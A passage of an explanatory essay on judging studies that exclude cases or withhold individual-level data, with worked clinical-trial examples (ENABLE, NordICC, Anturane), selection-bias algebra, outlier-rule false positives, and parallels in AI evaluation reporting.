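# Whether to trust published studies that withhold individual-level results or exclude cases

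## What a published result can leave out

Researchers who run a study collect a record for each case, such as a patient, an animal or a question put to an AI model. They seldom publish these records, called individual-level data. Readers usually get only summary data, which are totals, averages, percentages and some statement of how uncertain these are. The summary often covers fewer cases than the study started with, because some participants dropped out and the researchers removed others. Both practices can be proper. Patients have a claim to privacy, and a person who turns out not to have the disease under study probably does not belong in the average. But both leave readers dependent on decisions they cannot inspect. Medicine has argued about this for longest, and its journals have had a common reporting guideline, CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), since 1996. The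 same argument now arises over AI evaluations, where an organisation may publish a model's score and keep the test private.

A lost case is one whose outcome nobody observed, usually because the participant dropped out. An excluded case is one the researchers enrolled or observed but then chose to leave out of the analysis. Withheld data are data the researchers used but the reader cannot see.

### From patients to a published number

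In a randomised trial, chance decides which treatment each participant gets. The groups therefore differ at the start only by luck, and a difference at the end that is too large for luck points to the treatment. ENABLE, a trial at two German university hospitals, used this design to test electronic monitoring of how patients with early breast cancer were faring, with their care team tied in. The main outcome was quality of life. *Real-Time Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Monitoring With Digital Triage and Care-Team Integration* gives the count at each step:

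| Point in the trial | Patients left | Who disappeared there |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed for eligibility | 1,066 | |
| Randomised | 605 | 302 who did not meet the entry criteria, 72 who declined, 87 who joined a competing trial |
| Confirmed as eligible | 601 | 4 with newly discovered metastatic disease |
| Still taking part | 544 | 57 who withdrew consent or never activated the study app |
| Analysed for quality of life | 487 | 57 with no quality-of-life assessment after randomisation |

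So the result describes fewer than half of the patients whom the hospitals assessed, and about four in five of those they randomised. The shortfall after randomisation is more serious. The 461 patients who never enrolled cannot bias the comparison between the groups, because nobody had yet assigned them to one. In *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) treat the number of such patients as relevant only to how widely a result applies. Authors have also been less careful to report it. *Reporting of participant flow diagrams in published reports of randomized trials*, a 2011 review of 236 charts of these counts, found the number randomised in 98% of them and the number excluded before randomisation in only 71%.

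The loss of 118 patients after randomisation could bias the comparison, because treatment may affect how patients feel, and how they feel may affect whether they fill in a questionnaire. Leaving aside the four with metastases, the two groups lost similar numbers, 58 in the monitored group and 56 in the control group, but the reasons differed more. More control patients withdrew or never started the app (32 against 25), while more monitored patients stayed in the trial without supplying an assessment (33 against 24). These differences are small and may well be due to chance, but Hopewell and colleagues single out unequal causes of dropout, as well as unequal numbers, as grounds for concern.

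Removing the four patients with metastatic disease was a post-randomisation exclusion because their doctors found the metastases after assignment. Had the doctors found them earlier, these patients would have been among the 302 who failed the entry criteria, and no reader would have thought about them. Everyone in ENABLE knew which group each patient was in, so doctors may have looked harder for metastases in one group than in the other. That would hardly matter with four patients out of 605, but it might with forty.

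Published studies often combine lost and excluded cases in a single count. *Chronic Post-Surgical Pain at 3 Months After Breast Cancer Surgery*, a study that followed patients to see who developed lasting pain, enrolled 1,014 people and analysed 862. Of the missing 152, the researchers lost touch with 88, seven died and nine withdrew consent. Another 36 were evaluated outside the study period, and the researchers excluded them. The last twelve were duplicate records. The researchers' discretion could have played a part in excluding the 36, and losing touch with the 88 could have skewed the results if patients in pain were harder or easier to reach.

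The standard protection in a randomised trial is intention-to-treat analysis, in which researchers analyse everyone they randomised, in their assigned groups, whatever treatment each person took. ENABLE's analysis of 487 patients falls short of that standard. The researchers call these patients a "modified" intention-to-treat population, a term that Hopewell and colleagues advise authors to replace with a plain definition of who is in the analysis.

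Even an analysis labelled "intention-to-treat", without "modified", may leave out randomised patients. *Unrestricted kinematic alignment offers limited functional benefit over mechanical alignment* compares two ways of aligning an artificial knee. The researchers randomised 379 patients, removed 279 for insufficient two-year follow-up, and described their analysis of the remaining 100 as intention-to-treat. Many of the removals may be innocent, because recruitment ran until December 2024 and the later recruits could not yet have reached two years. But the patients analysed were only 26% of those randomised, and all of them had the operation they were assigned, so this is not an intention-to-treat analysis on any usual definition. The counts are also inconsistent. The text gives 158 and 121 as the numbers of patients removed from the two groups, while the caption of the flow diagram gives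 them as the numbers assigned to each group. A reader can find all this in a few minutes without patient records.

A trial's published result is a number with a margin of uncertainty. COVID STEROID 2 compared two doses of dexamethasone, an anti-inflammatory drug, in patients with severe covid-19. The researchers randomised 1,000 people, according to *Hyperglycemia and insulin use in patients with COVID-19 and severe hypoxemia*. A later reanalysis, *Causal Bayesian machine learning to assess treatment effect heterogeneity by dexamethasone dose*, reports 982 people in the intention-to-treat population and data on 90-day mortality for 968, with seven patients missing from each group. By 90 days, 157 of 490 patients on the higher dose had died, compared with 180 of 478 on the lower dose. After statistical adjustment, the risk of death on the higher dose was 0.87 times the risk on the lower, with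 a 99% confidence interval from 0.70 to 1.07.

A confidence interval is the range of effects compatible with the observed data; the usual 95% interval should contain the true value in 95 of 100 similar studies. Here the range includes 1, which would mean no difference. The p-value, often printed beside the interval, is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatments did not really differ. Both measure chance variation among the patients analysed, and neither accounts for the 32 randomised people who are not in those two fractions.

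A trial's published fractions also leave out the file they were calculated from, which has a row for each patient listing age, breathing support on arrival, survival and so on. Hopewell and colleagues report that researchers do not share this file for most randomised trials, and during the pandemic many authors who had said they would share theirs did not.

### From test items to a published score

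An AI evaluation loses cases at much the same points, though the terms are different. The test consists of items, each a question or task with a rule for scoring it. A run is one attempt by a model at one item, and a transcript is the full record of a run, including the prompts, the outputs and any actions the model took. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls an item a "task" and a run a "trial". It explains that evaluators run an item several times because a model's output varies, so the model may fail a task it passed before.

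The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* shows how much an average can leave out. The institute, a British government body, tested agents (models that can use tools and work through a task in many steps) based on nine models. Each agent faced 71 private hacking exercises, for a total of 6,390 runs, which works out at ten attempts per exercise. Many of the transcripts were as long as a novel. The institute most often reports such work as an average pass rate, the share of attempts that succeeded. But in these tests one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. The average can mislead even if no runs are excluded, because a reader who has only the pass rate will mistake a refusal for an inability.

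Runs also drop out between the attempt and the average. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, put 198 versions of school mathematics problems, in several languages, to each of twelve models. That makes 2,376 attempts, of which Beesetty analysed 2,316. Claude Sonnet 5, itself one of the twelve, graded every model's answers, and for 43 of the missing 60 it returned an empty form; the other 17 carried an error marker. These are breakdowns in the machinery and not wrong answers, but they fell very unevenly. Qwen2.5-32b lost 28 runs, while five models lost none. From the published counts, Qwen2.5-32b was right in 62 of its 170 remaining runs, or 36%. Had the missing runs counted as failures, it would have scored 31%. (An evaluator does have an option here that a doctor lacks, which is to run the item again.)

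Evaluators follow different conventions on whether to count a failed run as zero or exclude it. *Benchy* (2026), a proposal for a common benchmark format, includes a sample record of a 100-item test with 96 valid results, two outputs in the wrong form, two crashes, and an overall score of 0.86. That format counts both kinds of failure as zero. Beesetty excluded breakdowns from the denominator. Either choice is defensible, but a reader who sees only "0.86" cannot tell which one the evaluators made.

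Even when a study includes every run, a published average leaves out the individual results behind it. For *K-Bench* (2026), a test built from real requests to scientific agents, the evaluators ran 178 tasks for a total of 1,602 runs, and three judges scored each run, producing 4,806 assessments. The evaluators kept separate tables of runs, assessments and individual scores, and calculated almost every published figure from them. A reader would need these tables, not just the averages, to exclude a harsh judge or compare two models task by task.

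### Genuine records and the right cases

People who ask whether a result can be trusted are usually asking two questions at once. The first is whether the records exist and the researchers analysed them as described. The second is whether the analysed cases answer the question the study was supposed to answer. A study can pass one test and fail the other. A fraudster can invent 500 patients with perfect follow-up, while an honest team may report on only 100 of 379 patients.

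Medicine has been slow to separate flawed methods from false data. Researchers who pool the results of many trials routinely assess each trial's methods, but *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)* points out that they do not usually consider whether its data are false. In *INSPECT-SR*, Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025) supply up to 21 checks of whether a trial's data can be trusted, and deliberately leave bias and generalisability to other tools. They recommend doing these checks first, since there is little point in assessing the bias of a trial whose data are unsound. They also warn that failing the checks does not prove fraud, because an honest error can ruin a data set too. The problem is large enough to affect medical advice. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a review that found 847 systematic reviews containing retracted trials; removing those trials changed the size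 of the effect in 16% of the pooled analyses and its direction in just over 8%.

Withholding individual-level results mainly makes it harder to tell whether the data are genuine, because totals are easy to make up and hard to check. Hopewell and colleagues write that some false trials become evident only when someone inspects the raw data, as happened with several trials of the drug ivermectin against covid-19.

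The main risk of excluding cases is that those left may be the wrong ones to analyse, even when every record is in order. *SWE-Prometheus* (2026) measures how far AI models improve the engineering practices of real software projects, and averages the improvement only over runs that left the software working and produced evidence to score. Two models, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, have the same average, 0.5760, but Kimi-K3 broke the software in one of 22 tasks and GLM-5.3-Flash in five. The paper reports these counts in the same table as the averages, and the evaluators give every excluded run a code for the reason. Even so, a company choosing a model to work freely on its own code would be unwise to treat the two as equal.

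These problems can overlap. If researchers exclude cases without disclosing it, they may have analysed the wrong cases, and their description of the analysis is also false. If they withhold the records, no outsider can put the excluded cases back to see what changes.

Disclosing exclusions is valuable even when the data are withheld. Readers who know how many cases the researchers removed, from which group and why, can at least challenge the decision. The reason needs to be specific. Hopewell and colleagues do not accept "protocol deviation" as sufficient justification for removing a randomised participant, and ask for the exact reason. If a paper does not disclose an exclusion, readers have nothing to challenge, except occasionally when the reported counts do not add up.

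Eligibility criteria that researchers fix and publish before enrolment are the least worrying kind of exclusion. They narrow the population, but readers can see how. Someone who removes a case after enrolment may already know the patient's group or the run's score, and could use that knowledge to favour a particular result.

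## How removing cases changes a result

Suppose researchers randomly assign 500 patients to a drug that does nothing and 500 to a placebo, and 50 patients in each group have a heart attack. The researchers then remove 20 of the treated patients who had heart attacks, or 2% of all patients in the trial, perhaps on the grounds that these 20 had missed doses. Their published result is 30 heart attacks among 480 treated patients (6.25%) and 50 among 500 controls (10%). A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05, so most readers would conclude that the drug works.

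### Which removals matter

The size of the error follows from some simple algebra, which is easiest with odds. The odds of an event are the number of patients who had it divided by the number who did not. Dividing the treated group's odds by the control group's odds gives the odds ratio, which is 1 if the treatment makes no difference and below 1 if treated patients have fewer events. Call the four counts a, b, c and d:

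| | Event | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | a | b |
| Control | c | d |

The true odds ratio is (a/b) / (c/d). Now let s(treated, event) be the share of treated patients with events whom the researchers keep in the analysis, and define the other three shares in the same way. The count a shrinks to a × s(treated, event), and b, c and d shrink by their own shares. Putting the reduced counts into the odds ratio, and moving the shares to one side, gives:

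observed odds ratio = true odds ratio × [s(treated, event) × s(control, no event)] / [s(treated, no event) × s(control, event)]

In the example, the researchers kept 30 of the 50 treated patients who had heart attacks and kept all the other patients, so the factor in the formula is 30/50, or 0.6. The true odds ratio was 1, so the observed one is 0.60.

The factor equals 1 if the share of patients with events who are kept, divided by the share of patients without events who are kept, is the same in both groups. This happens when removal depends only on the group or only on the outcome. It also happens when both matter but act separately, so that each share kept is a group share multiplied by an outcome share. The table applies several patterns of removal to the same useless drug.

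| Patients removed | Number removed | Treated: events/total | Control: events/total | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 50/500 | 50/500 | 1.00 |
| Half the treated group, whatever their outcome | 250 | 25/250 | 50/500 | 1.00 |
| Half of all patients with events | 50 | 25/475 | 25/475 | 1.00 |
| Half the treated group, then 40% of the remaining patients with events in both groups | 280 | 15/240 | 30/480 | 1.00 |
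| 20 treated patients with events | 20 | 30/480 | 50/500 | 0.60 |
| 20 treated patients with events and 20 controls without | 40 | 30/480 | 50/480 | 0.57 |

The number of patients removed is therefore a poor guide to the bias. The knee trial that dropped 279 of its 379 patients may have an unbiased odds ratio if it excluded them only because they had enrolled too late for a two-year check, although it would still have lost most of its precision. The last row is more worrying for readers because the bias is slightly worse than before, even though the two groups lost the same number of patients, which looks reassuring in a flow diagram.

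Removing cases can distort other measures even when the odds ratio remains unbiased. For example, an effective drug might result in 50 events among 500 treated patients, compared with 100 among 500 controls. If the researchers remove half of the patients with events from each group, the odds ratio stays at 0.44, but the risk difference falls from 10 percentage points to about 6. Epidemiologists rely on this stability of the odds ratio in case-control studies, where they include most of the people who have a disease and only a small sample of those who do not. They can estimate the odds ratio from such a sample, but not the risk of disease.

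### How innocent removals bias a comparison

Excluding patients can bias a result even if the researchers never look at the outcomes. Suppose that each group of 500 contains 100 frail patients, of whom 30 have heart attacks, and 400 robust ones, of whom 20 do. The drug still has no effect on the heart, but it causes nausea, and half of the frail patients in the treated group stop taking it. Nobody stops taking the placebo. When the researchers remove everyone who stopped, 35 heart attacks remain among 450 treated patients, compared with 50 among 500 controls, which gives an odds ratio of 0.76. The drug looks protective because the rule removed frail patients from only one group, and this would happen even if the researchers wrote the rule before the trial began and applied it honestly.

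Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether a case goes missing. Data are missing completely at random if the loss has nothing to do with the patients, as when a faulty freezer destroys some of the blood samples. Such a loss makes the study smaller but does not bias its result.

Data are called "missing at random", rather misleadingly, if the loss is unrelated to the missing outcome among patients who are alike in everything the researchers recorded. The loss of the frail patients fits this definition if the researchers recorded frailty. They can then compare frail patients across the two groups (15 heart attacks in 50 patients and 30 in 100, both 30%) and robust patients likewise (5% in each group), and the apparent benefit disappears.

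Data are missing not at random if whether an outcome is missing still depends on what it was, even after the researchers account for everything they recorded. If nobody had recorded frailty, this would be true of the same trial, and no analysis of the remaining patients could reveal the problem. The 20 heart attacks removed in the first example are also missing not at random.

The remaining data cannot show whether outcomes are missing at random, because the evidence needed to tell is in the missing outcomes. In ENABLE, the breast cancer trial, 57 patients stayed but never supplied a quality-of-life assessment, perhaps because they were too ill to answer or felt too well to see the need. Adjusting for age and stage of disease helps only to the extent that those factors explain why the assessments are missing. Excluded cases are easier to deal with than lost ones, since the researchers often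 know their outcomes and can run the analysis with and without those cases.

In the frailty example, both the drug and frailty affected whether a patient remained in the analysis. Restricting a study to people who share a common effect of two factors creates an association between those factors, even if they are unrelated in the population. Among the patients who remained, 11% of the treated group and 20% of the controls were frail.

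Observational studies are especially prone to this because they often draw on people who have already been selected in some way. In a town of 10,000 people where 10% have asthma, 10% have gallstones and the two conditions are unrelated, 100 people would have both, 900 only asthma, 900 only gallstones and 8,100 neither. If the local hospital admits 80% of people with both conditions, 50% of those with one and 5% of those with neither, its patients will include 530 people with asthma, of whom 80 (15%) have gallstones, and 855 without asthma, of whom 450 (53%) do. In a study of these patients alone, asthma would appear to protect strongly against gallstones, because people without asthma usually needed some other reason to be in hospital, and gallstones were often that reason. The formula for the odds ratio also applies here, with asthma in place of treatment and gallstones in place of the event,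 and the factor is (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.5), or 0.16.

In a trial, randomisation prevents this only until the assigned treatment begins to affect who stays.

### Exclusions that change the question

Some exclusions leave a fair comparison but change the question being studied, as when a trial enrols only people under 65. To distinguish this from bias, a reader has to know exactly what the study was meant to estimate, which statisticians call the estimand.

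The E9(R1) guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common standards for drug trials, asks researchers to define the estimand, meaning the treatment effect they want to estimate. Regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have adopted it. Researchers must specify the patients of interest, the treatments they are comparing, the outcome, the summary measure (such as a difference in risk) and how they will handle intercurrent events. These are events after randomisation that affect the meaning of the outcome or prevent it from existing, such as never starting the drug, stopping it early, or taking a different medicine because the first is not enough.

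The guideline lists five strategies. The table applies them to a trial of a painkiller in which some patients also took a stronger "rescue" painkiller.

| Strategy | Treatment of patients who took the rescue drug | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use their final pain result regardless | Does prescribing the painkiller reduce pain, given that patients may take other drugs as well? |
| Composite | Count taking the rescue drug as a failure | Does the painkiller keep patients free of both pain and rescue drugs? |
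| While on treatment | Use their pain results up to the first rescue dose | Does the painkiller reduce pain for as long as patients rely on it alone? |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the pain they would have had without the rescue drug | Would the painkiller reduce pain if patients had nothing else to take? |
| Principal stratum | Restrict the analysis by whether patients would have needed rescue under a given treatment | Does the painkiller help, for example, people who would not need rescue in either group? |

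These choices can affect a result more than chance variation does. Suppose each group has 200 patients. In the treated group, 40 take the rescue drug, and 12 of them are in pain at the end, as are 38 of the other 160. In the placebo group, 100 take the rescue drug, and 30 of them are in pain at the end, as are 20 of the other 100. Under the treatment policy strategy, the painkiller shows no benefit, because 50 patients in each group end up in pain. Under the composite strategy, it shows a clear benefit, with a failure rate of 39% against 60% for placebo. Both results are correct, and a doctor might reasonably want to know either.

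If the researchers remove everyone who took the rescue drug, 24% of the remaining treated patients are in pain, compared with 20% of the remaining controls, so the painkiller appears to do slight harm. The patients who got by without rescue on placebo probably had mild pain to begin with, while those who got by on the painkiller included people with worse pain whom it had helped. This comparison therefore differs from the principal stratum strategy, which requires the same sort of people in both groups. Researchers can identify a principal stratum only by making further assumptions, because nobody can observe what a patient would have done in the other group.

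Depending on the trial, the same exclusion can change which patients the result applies to or bias the result itself. ENABLE excluded four patients with metastases, which limits its result to patients without known metastases. This would also bias the comparison only if doctors searched harder for metastases in one group than in the other.

### The NordICC dispute

Researchers still argue about both kinds of exclusion in NordICC, the first randomised trial to report the long-term effects of screening colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The trialists drew people aged 55 to 64 from population registers in Poland, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, and invited a random third of them to have a single colonoscopy. The published results leave out the Netherlands because of restrictions on its data, which changes the population but should not bias the comparison. After ten years,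 259 of the 28,220 people invited and 622 of the 56,365 not invited had been diagnosed with colorectal cancer. The trialists estimated a risk ratio (the invited group's risk divided by the other group's) of 0.82. Many specialists had expected a much stronger effect, although only 42% of those invited had the colonoscopy.

People already diagnosed with colorectal cancer were not eligible for the trial. Cancer registries receive reports late, so the trialists learned of some earlier diagnoses only after randomisation and removed those people then. The rule is sensible because screening cannot affect a diagnosis that someone has already received. Randomisation should have made such people about equally common in both groups, but Brenner, Holland-Letz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Accounting for differential exclusions in the Nordic-European initiative on colorectal cancer trial* that the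 trialists removed a smaller share of invited people (57 of 28,277, or 0.20%) than of the other group (164 of 56,529, or 0.29%; p = 0.018). The trialists also removed people who had died before randomisation, in similar shares of 0.42% and 0.45%.

If the trialists had removed invited people at the same rate as the others, they would have removed 82, which is 25 more than they did. In *Looking at randomized trials with the critical eyes of epidemiologists* (2025), Brenner, Heisser and Hoffmeister assume that these 25 people stayed in the trial and that the trialists counted their old cancers as new ones. Subtracting 25 from the invited group's 259 cancers lowers the risk ratio from 0.83 (by a slightly simpler calculation than the trialists') to 0.75 and increases the difference in risk from 0.22 to 0.31 percentage points. Brenner and colleagues conclude that the trial may have underestimated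 the effect of screening by close to a third.

Brenner and colleagues have a plausible explanation. A registry might have listed a suspected cancer before the trial, which a screening colonoscopy then confirmed. The registry could have replaced the original date with the date of confirmation, making an old cancer look new. This would happen mostly to people who had the colonoscopy. But they had only published totals, and they acknowledge that they could not investigate the cause.

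Their correction works only if the 25 were really in the trial under the wrong date. They also argue that it would be right even if the imbalance arose by chance, because a chance shortage of cancers just before randomisation should go with a surplus just after it. But if the draw happened to put fewer people with old diagnoses in the invited group, removing everyone with an old diagnosis leaves two comparable groups and nothing to correct. The trialists could probably settle this by checking the registry history of the invited group's cancers, starting with the 62 that the screening itself detected.

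The trialists do not appear to have answered the criticism about unequal exclusions in print. *Long-term effects of colonoscopy screening on colorectal cancer incidence and mortality* (Kaminski, Kalager and Loberg, 2026) reports 375 cancers among 28,217 invited people and 912 among 56,366 others after 13 years, with a risk ratio of 0.81. The invited group is only three people smaller than in the ten-year report, so the trialists have evidently not removed another 25 cases. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Colonoscopy screening lowered colorectal cancer incidence 19% over 13 years* lists the limitations that the trialists acknowledged, which do not include unequal exclusions. The issue matters less as new cancers accumulate. Subtracting the same 25 cases from the invited group's 13-year total would move a simple risk ratio from 0.82 to 0.77.

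The other argument is about cancers that were present but undiagnosed when the trial began, which a colonoscopy can find but cannot prevent. Brenner, Heisser and colleagues (2023), in *When gold standards are not so golden*, therefore recalculated the ten-year result without them. Nobody knows how many there were. Under their main assumption, that 0.52% of each group had one, the risks fall from 0.98% and 1.20% to 0.46% and 0.68%, and the risk ratio falls from 0.82 to 0.68. Under their most extreme assumption, the ratio is 0.48.

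In response, Michael Bretthauer (one of the trial's leaders) and a colleague agreed that a study of new disease should in theory exclude people who already have it, but they considered this impossible in practice. They described the methods in Brenner's reanalyses as "crude and based on several uncertain assumptions", according to Piccininni, Didelez and Stensrud (2025), in *Choosing a sensible contrast makes “prevalence bias” irrelevant in screening colonoscopy trials*.

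Piccininni and colleagues noticed that the risk difference is 0.22 percentage points in all of these scenarios. Removing the same share of people from each group, all of them certain to be diagnosed with cancer, lowers both risks by nearly the same amount. If that share is d, the removal multiplies the risk difference by 1/(1 − d). With d at 0.52%, the difference grows by about half a percent of its value, too little to change the rounded figure. The risk ratio changes considerably because the same 0.52% accounts for 53% of the cancers in the invited group but only 43% in the other group.

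The argument depends on these cancers being found within ten years in both groups. It would partly fail if people in the uninvited group died of something else first, or if screening found cancers that would never have caused symptoms. Piccininni and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter much when follow-up is long and the population has a low risk of dying. The risk difference is also an incomplete measure of screening because it leaves out the benefit of finding an existing cancer early.

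Excluding the cancers already present thus mostly changes the question from the effect on everyone eligible for screening to the effect on those who were free of cancer. Someone deciding whether to fund a screening programme can use the risk difference and largely ignore this exclusion. But the 25 possibly misdated cases would all be in one group, so they would distort the risk difference as well as the ratio.

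### How large the bias is in practice

The best way to measure the effect of exclusions is to obtain the individual records, put the excluded patients back and repeat the analysis. Tierney, Vale and colleagues (2015), in *Individual Participant Data (IPD) Meta-analyses of Randomised Controlled Trials*, describe the results of doing this for 14 meta-analyses of cancer treatments, which combined the results of 133 trials. In 69% of the trials, the original researchers had excluded between 0.3% and 38% of the patients they randomised, often more from the group receiving the new treatment. The reviewers recovered data for about 1,800 excluded patients. Leaving these patients out would have favoured the new treatments, though only slightly in most of the meta-analyses.

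The exception was chemotherapy for soft tissue sarcoma, a cancer of tissues such as muscle and fat. With only the patients in the original analyses, the hazard ratio was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.00), meaning that at any given time patients on chemotherapy were dying at 0.85 times the rate of the others. With all available patients restored, it was 0.90 (0.77 to 1.04), so the apparent benefit shrank by a third. The first result is on the edge of statistical significance and the second is not significant, so a doctor might well have drawn different conclusions from them.

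Returning every excluded patient to the analysis is not always right. Tierney and colleagues also describe a trial in multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, in which for about six months every new patient went into the chemotherapy group because the radiotherapy equipment was unavailable. These patients had not been randomly assigned, so the reviewers excluded them, which made the comparison fairer.

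Most researchers cannot get the records, so they instead compare trials that excluded patients with trials that did not. In *The effects of excluding patients from the analysis in randomised controlled trials*, Nüesch, Trelle and colleagues (2009) compared 167 osteoarthritis trials from 14 meta-analyses. Trials with exclusions showed benefits that were, on average, 0.13 standard deviations larger. The confidence interval ran from 0.29 larger to 0.04 smaller, so the average difference could be due to chance. Nüesch and colleagues concluded that exclusions often bias results, but that the size and direction of the bias are unpredictable.

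Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016) reviewed research of this kind in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* and found similarly mixed results. In one included study, trials that reported a "modified" intention-to-treat analysis made treatments look better on average, with odds ratios 0.80 times those of trials that reported a full one (interval 0.69 to 0.94). But the difference varied a lot between treatments. On the usual statistical assumptions, the published spread implies that the ratio for a particular treatment could easily be anything from about 0.5 to 1.4. A reader therefore cannot correct a modified analysis by adjusting its result by a standard amount.

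In another study covered by the review, trials that lost more than 20% of their patients showed no such exaggeration. Their odds ratios were 1.07 times those of trials with fewer losses, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.25. All these comparisons are between different trials, which may also differ in other ways, so they are weaker evidence than the cancer records. Still, heavy losses seem to have distorted results less on average than a modified analysis did, possibly because patients usually decide for themselves whether to drop out, whereas researchers decide whom a modified analysis leaves out.

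## Exclusions decided after the results are known

Suppose researchers test a stroke drug on mice and measure the volume of brain damage in cubic millimetres. The volumes are 30, 33, 36, 39, 42, 45, 48 and 63 in the eight treated mice, and 38, 42, 45, 48, 52, 55, 58 and 62 in the eight controls. The treated mouse with 63 looks odd, and scientists often remove an outlier (a value far from the others) because it may reflect a botched operation or a misread scan. Most rules for removing outliers set a limit in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread around the mean.

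| Rule | Mice removed | Treated mean | Control mean | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every mouse | None | 42 | 50 | 0.11 |
| Remove values over 2 standard deviations from the mean of all 16 | None | 42 | 50 | 0.11 |
| Remove values over 1.5 standard deviations from the mean of all 16 | Treated 30 and 63, control 62 | 40.5 | 48.3 | 0.055 |
| Remove values over 2 standard deviations from the mean of the mouse's own group | Treated 63 | 39 | 50 | 0.014 |

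Many referees would accept any of these rules. But if the researchers try all four and publish the last, their p-value of 0.014 is misleading, because its calculation assumes that they would have used the same rule whatever the data looked like.

Groups this small are common in animal research, where losing one or two animals can change the result. Holman and colleagues (2016) simulated such losses in *Where Have All the Rodents Gone?* Random losses made real effects harder to detect, while selective removal, such as dropping outliers, greatly increased false positives (significant results where no effect exists). They also reviewed published experiments on stroke and cancer and found that most papers did not adequately report what happened to missing animals. Often the only sign of a loss is that there are fewer animals in the results section than in the methods section.

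### Why trying several rules produces false positives

If a drug does nothing, a single test at the usual threshold of 0.05 has a 5% chance of a false positive. With k independent tests, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 9.8% for two tests, 23% for five and 40% for ten.

Different exclusion rules applied to the same data tend to give similar results, because most of the cases stay the same. Two tests that always agreed would have a combined false-positive rate of 5%, the same as one test. If their results have a correlation of 0.5 (where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), the rate is about 9.1%. The result after leaving out a random tenth of the cases has a correlation of about 0.95 with the full analysis, so a researcher who picks the better of those two results has a false-positive rate of only about 6.5%.

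That is a modest increase, but removing outliers changes the result more than removing a random tenth of the data, because outliers affect the mean and the spread more than other cases do. Researchers also have many exclusion rules to choose from. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) looked at how psychologists treated reaction times in about 30 articles. Some discarded responses faster than 100 milliseconds, and others discarded those faster than 300. The limit for "too slow" ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, and some researchers used percentages or standard deviations instead. None of these choices is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can defend whichever one gives the desired result.

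Simmons and colleagues then simulated experiments with no real effect, usually with 20 people in each of two groups, running each scenario 15,000 times. A researcher who could choose between two outcome measures, correlated at 0.5, or their average had a false-positive rate of 9.5%. The rate was 7.7% for a researcher who tested once and added ten people per group if the result was not significant, 11.7% for one who could adjust for gender, and 12.6% for one who could drop one of three experimental groups. Combining all four kinds of flexibility raised the rate to 60.7%. The simulations did not include removing individual participants, which Simmons and colleagues list among the choices that could raise the rate further.

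Simmons and colleagues also ran an experiment to show how misleading selective reporting can be. They first reported that, among 20 students, those who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were almost a year and a half younger, according to their dates of birth, than those who listened to an instrumental track (p = 0.040). Later in the same paper, they disclosed that 34 students had taken part and that the first report had left out a group who heard a children's song. They had also tested the data after every ten or so students and adjusted for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, the p-value was 0.33.

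Simulations of exclusion itself have found smaller but still serious effects. In *Reaction times*, combining several outlier rules with different averages and data transformations gave false-positive rates of up to 17%. Researchers seem to use this freedom. In a survey by John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 38% of respondents admitted deciding whether to exclude data after checking how doing so would affect the results. Vankov (2023) found that the same researchers used different outlier rules in different papers on the same phenomenon.

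This can happen even when the researcher is honest and runs only one analysis. A researcher who looks at the data, notices the mouse with a value of 63 and sincerely decides that the value must be an error has still chosen an exclusion rule because of the data. The same researcher might have kept the value if it had been in the control group and made the drug look better. Readers cannot correct the p-value for this, because they do not know how many rules the researcher tried or would have been willing to use.

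### Outliers removed group by group

The last rule in the mouse example is a problem even if the researchers choose it in advance. It removes a treated mouse with 63 and keeps a control mouse with 62, because it compares each mouse only with its own group. André (2021), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher’s Hypothesis*, found that removing outliers separately within each group can raise the false-positive rate as high as 43%. The simulations covered samples of 50, 100 and 250, both bell-shaped and skewed data, and cut-offs from 1.5 to 3 units of spread. Removing outliers without regard to group never increased the false-positive rate in these simulations. If a treatment has no effect at all, such a rule removes the same cases however chance assigned them to groups, so it cannot favour either group.

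That protection depends on the treatment having no effect. Karch (2024), in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, repeated the simulations with a real difference of 0.8 standard deviations between the groups. In one typical case, with a sample of 250 and a cut-off of two standard deviations, the estimated difference was 18% too small, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 56% of the time. Both groups shared the same cut-off, so it removed mainly low values from the lower group and high values from the higher one. Karch also found inflated false-positive rates when the groups had equal means but one was much more variable than the other, particularly with skewed data.

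*The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, a published reply to André, defends removing outliers separately within each group where a common cut-off would make selection bias worse. So no rule is safe in every case. Removing a physically impossible reaction time is clearly right. For values that are merely unusual, Karch recommends keeping them and using statistical methods that extreme values do not easily distort, which seems better to me than any cut-off.

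### The Anturane Reinfarction Trial

The best-known case of patients being excluded after their outcomes were known is the Anturane Reinfarction Trial of the 1970s. It tested whether sulfinpyrazone (sold by Ciba-Geigy as Anturane) prevented deaths among people who had survived a heart attack about a month earlier. More than 1,500 patients received either the drug or a placebo. Ciba-Geigy reported 43 cardiac deaths on the drug and 62 on placebo (p = 0.058). It also reported an especially large reduction in sudden deaths during the first six months. In November 1979, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended approving the drug for preventing these early sudden deaths. The FDA refused in April 1980, and two of its staff, Temple and Pledger, published their criticisms that December.

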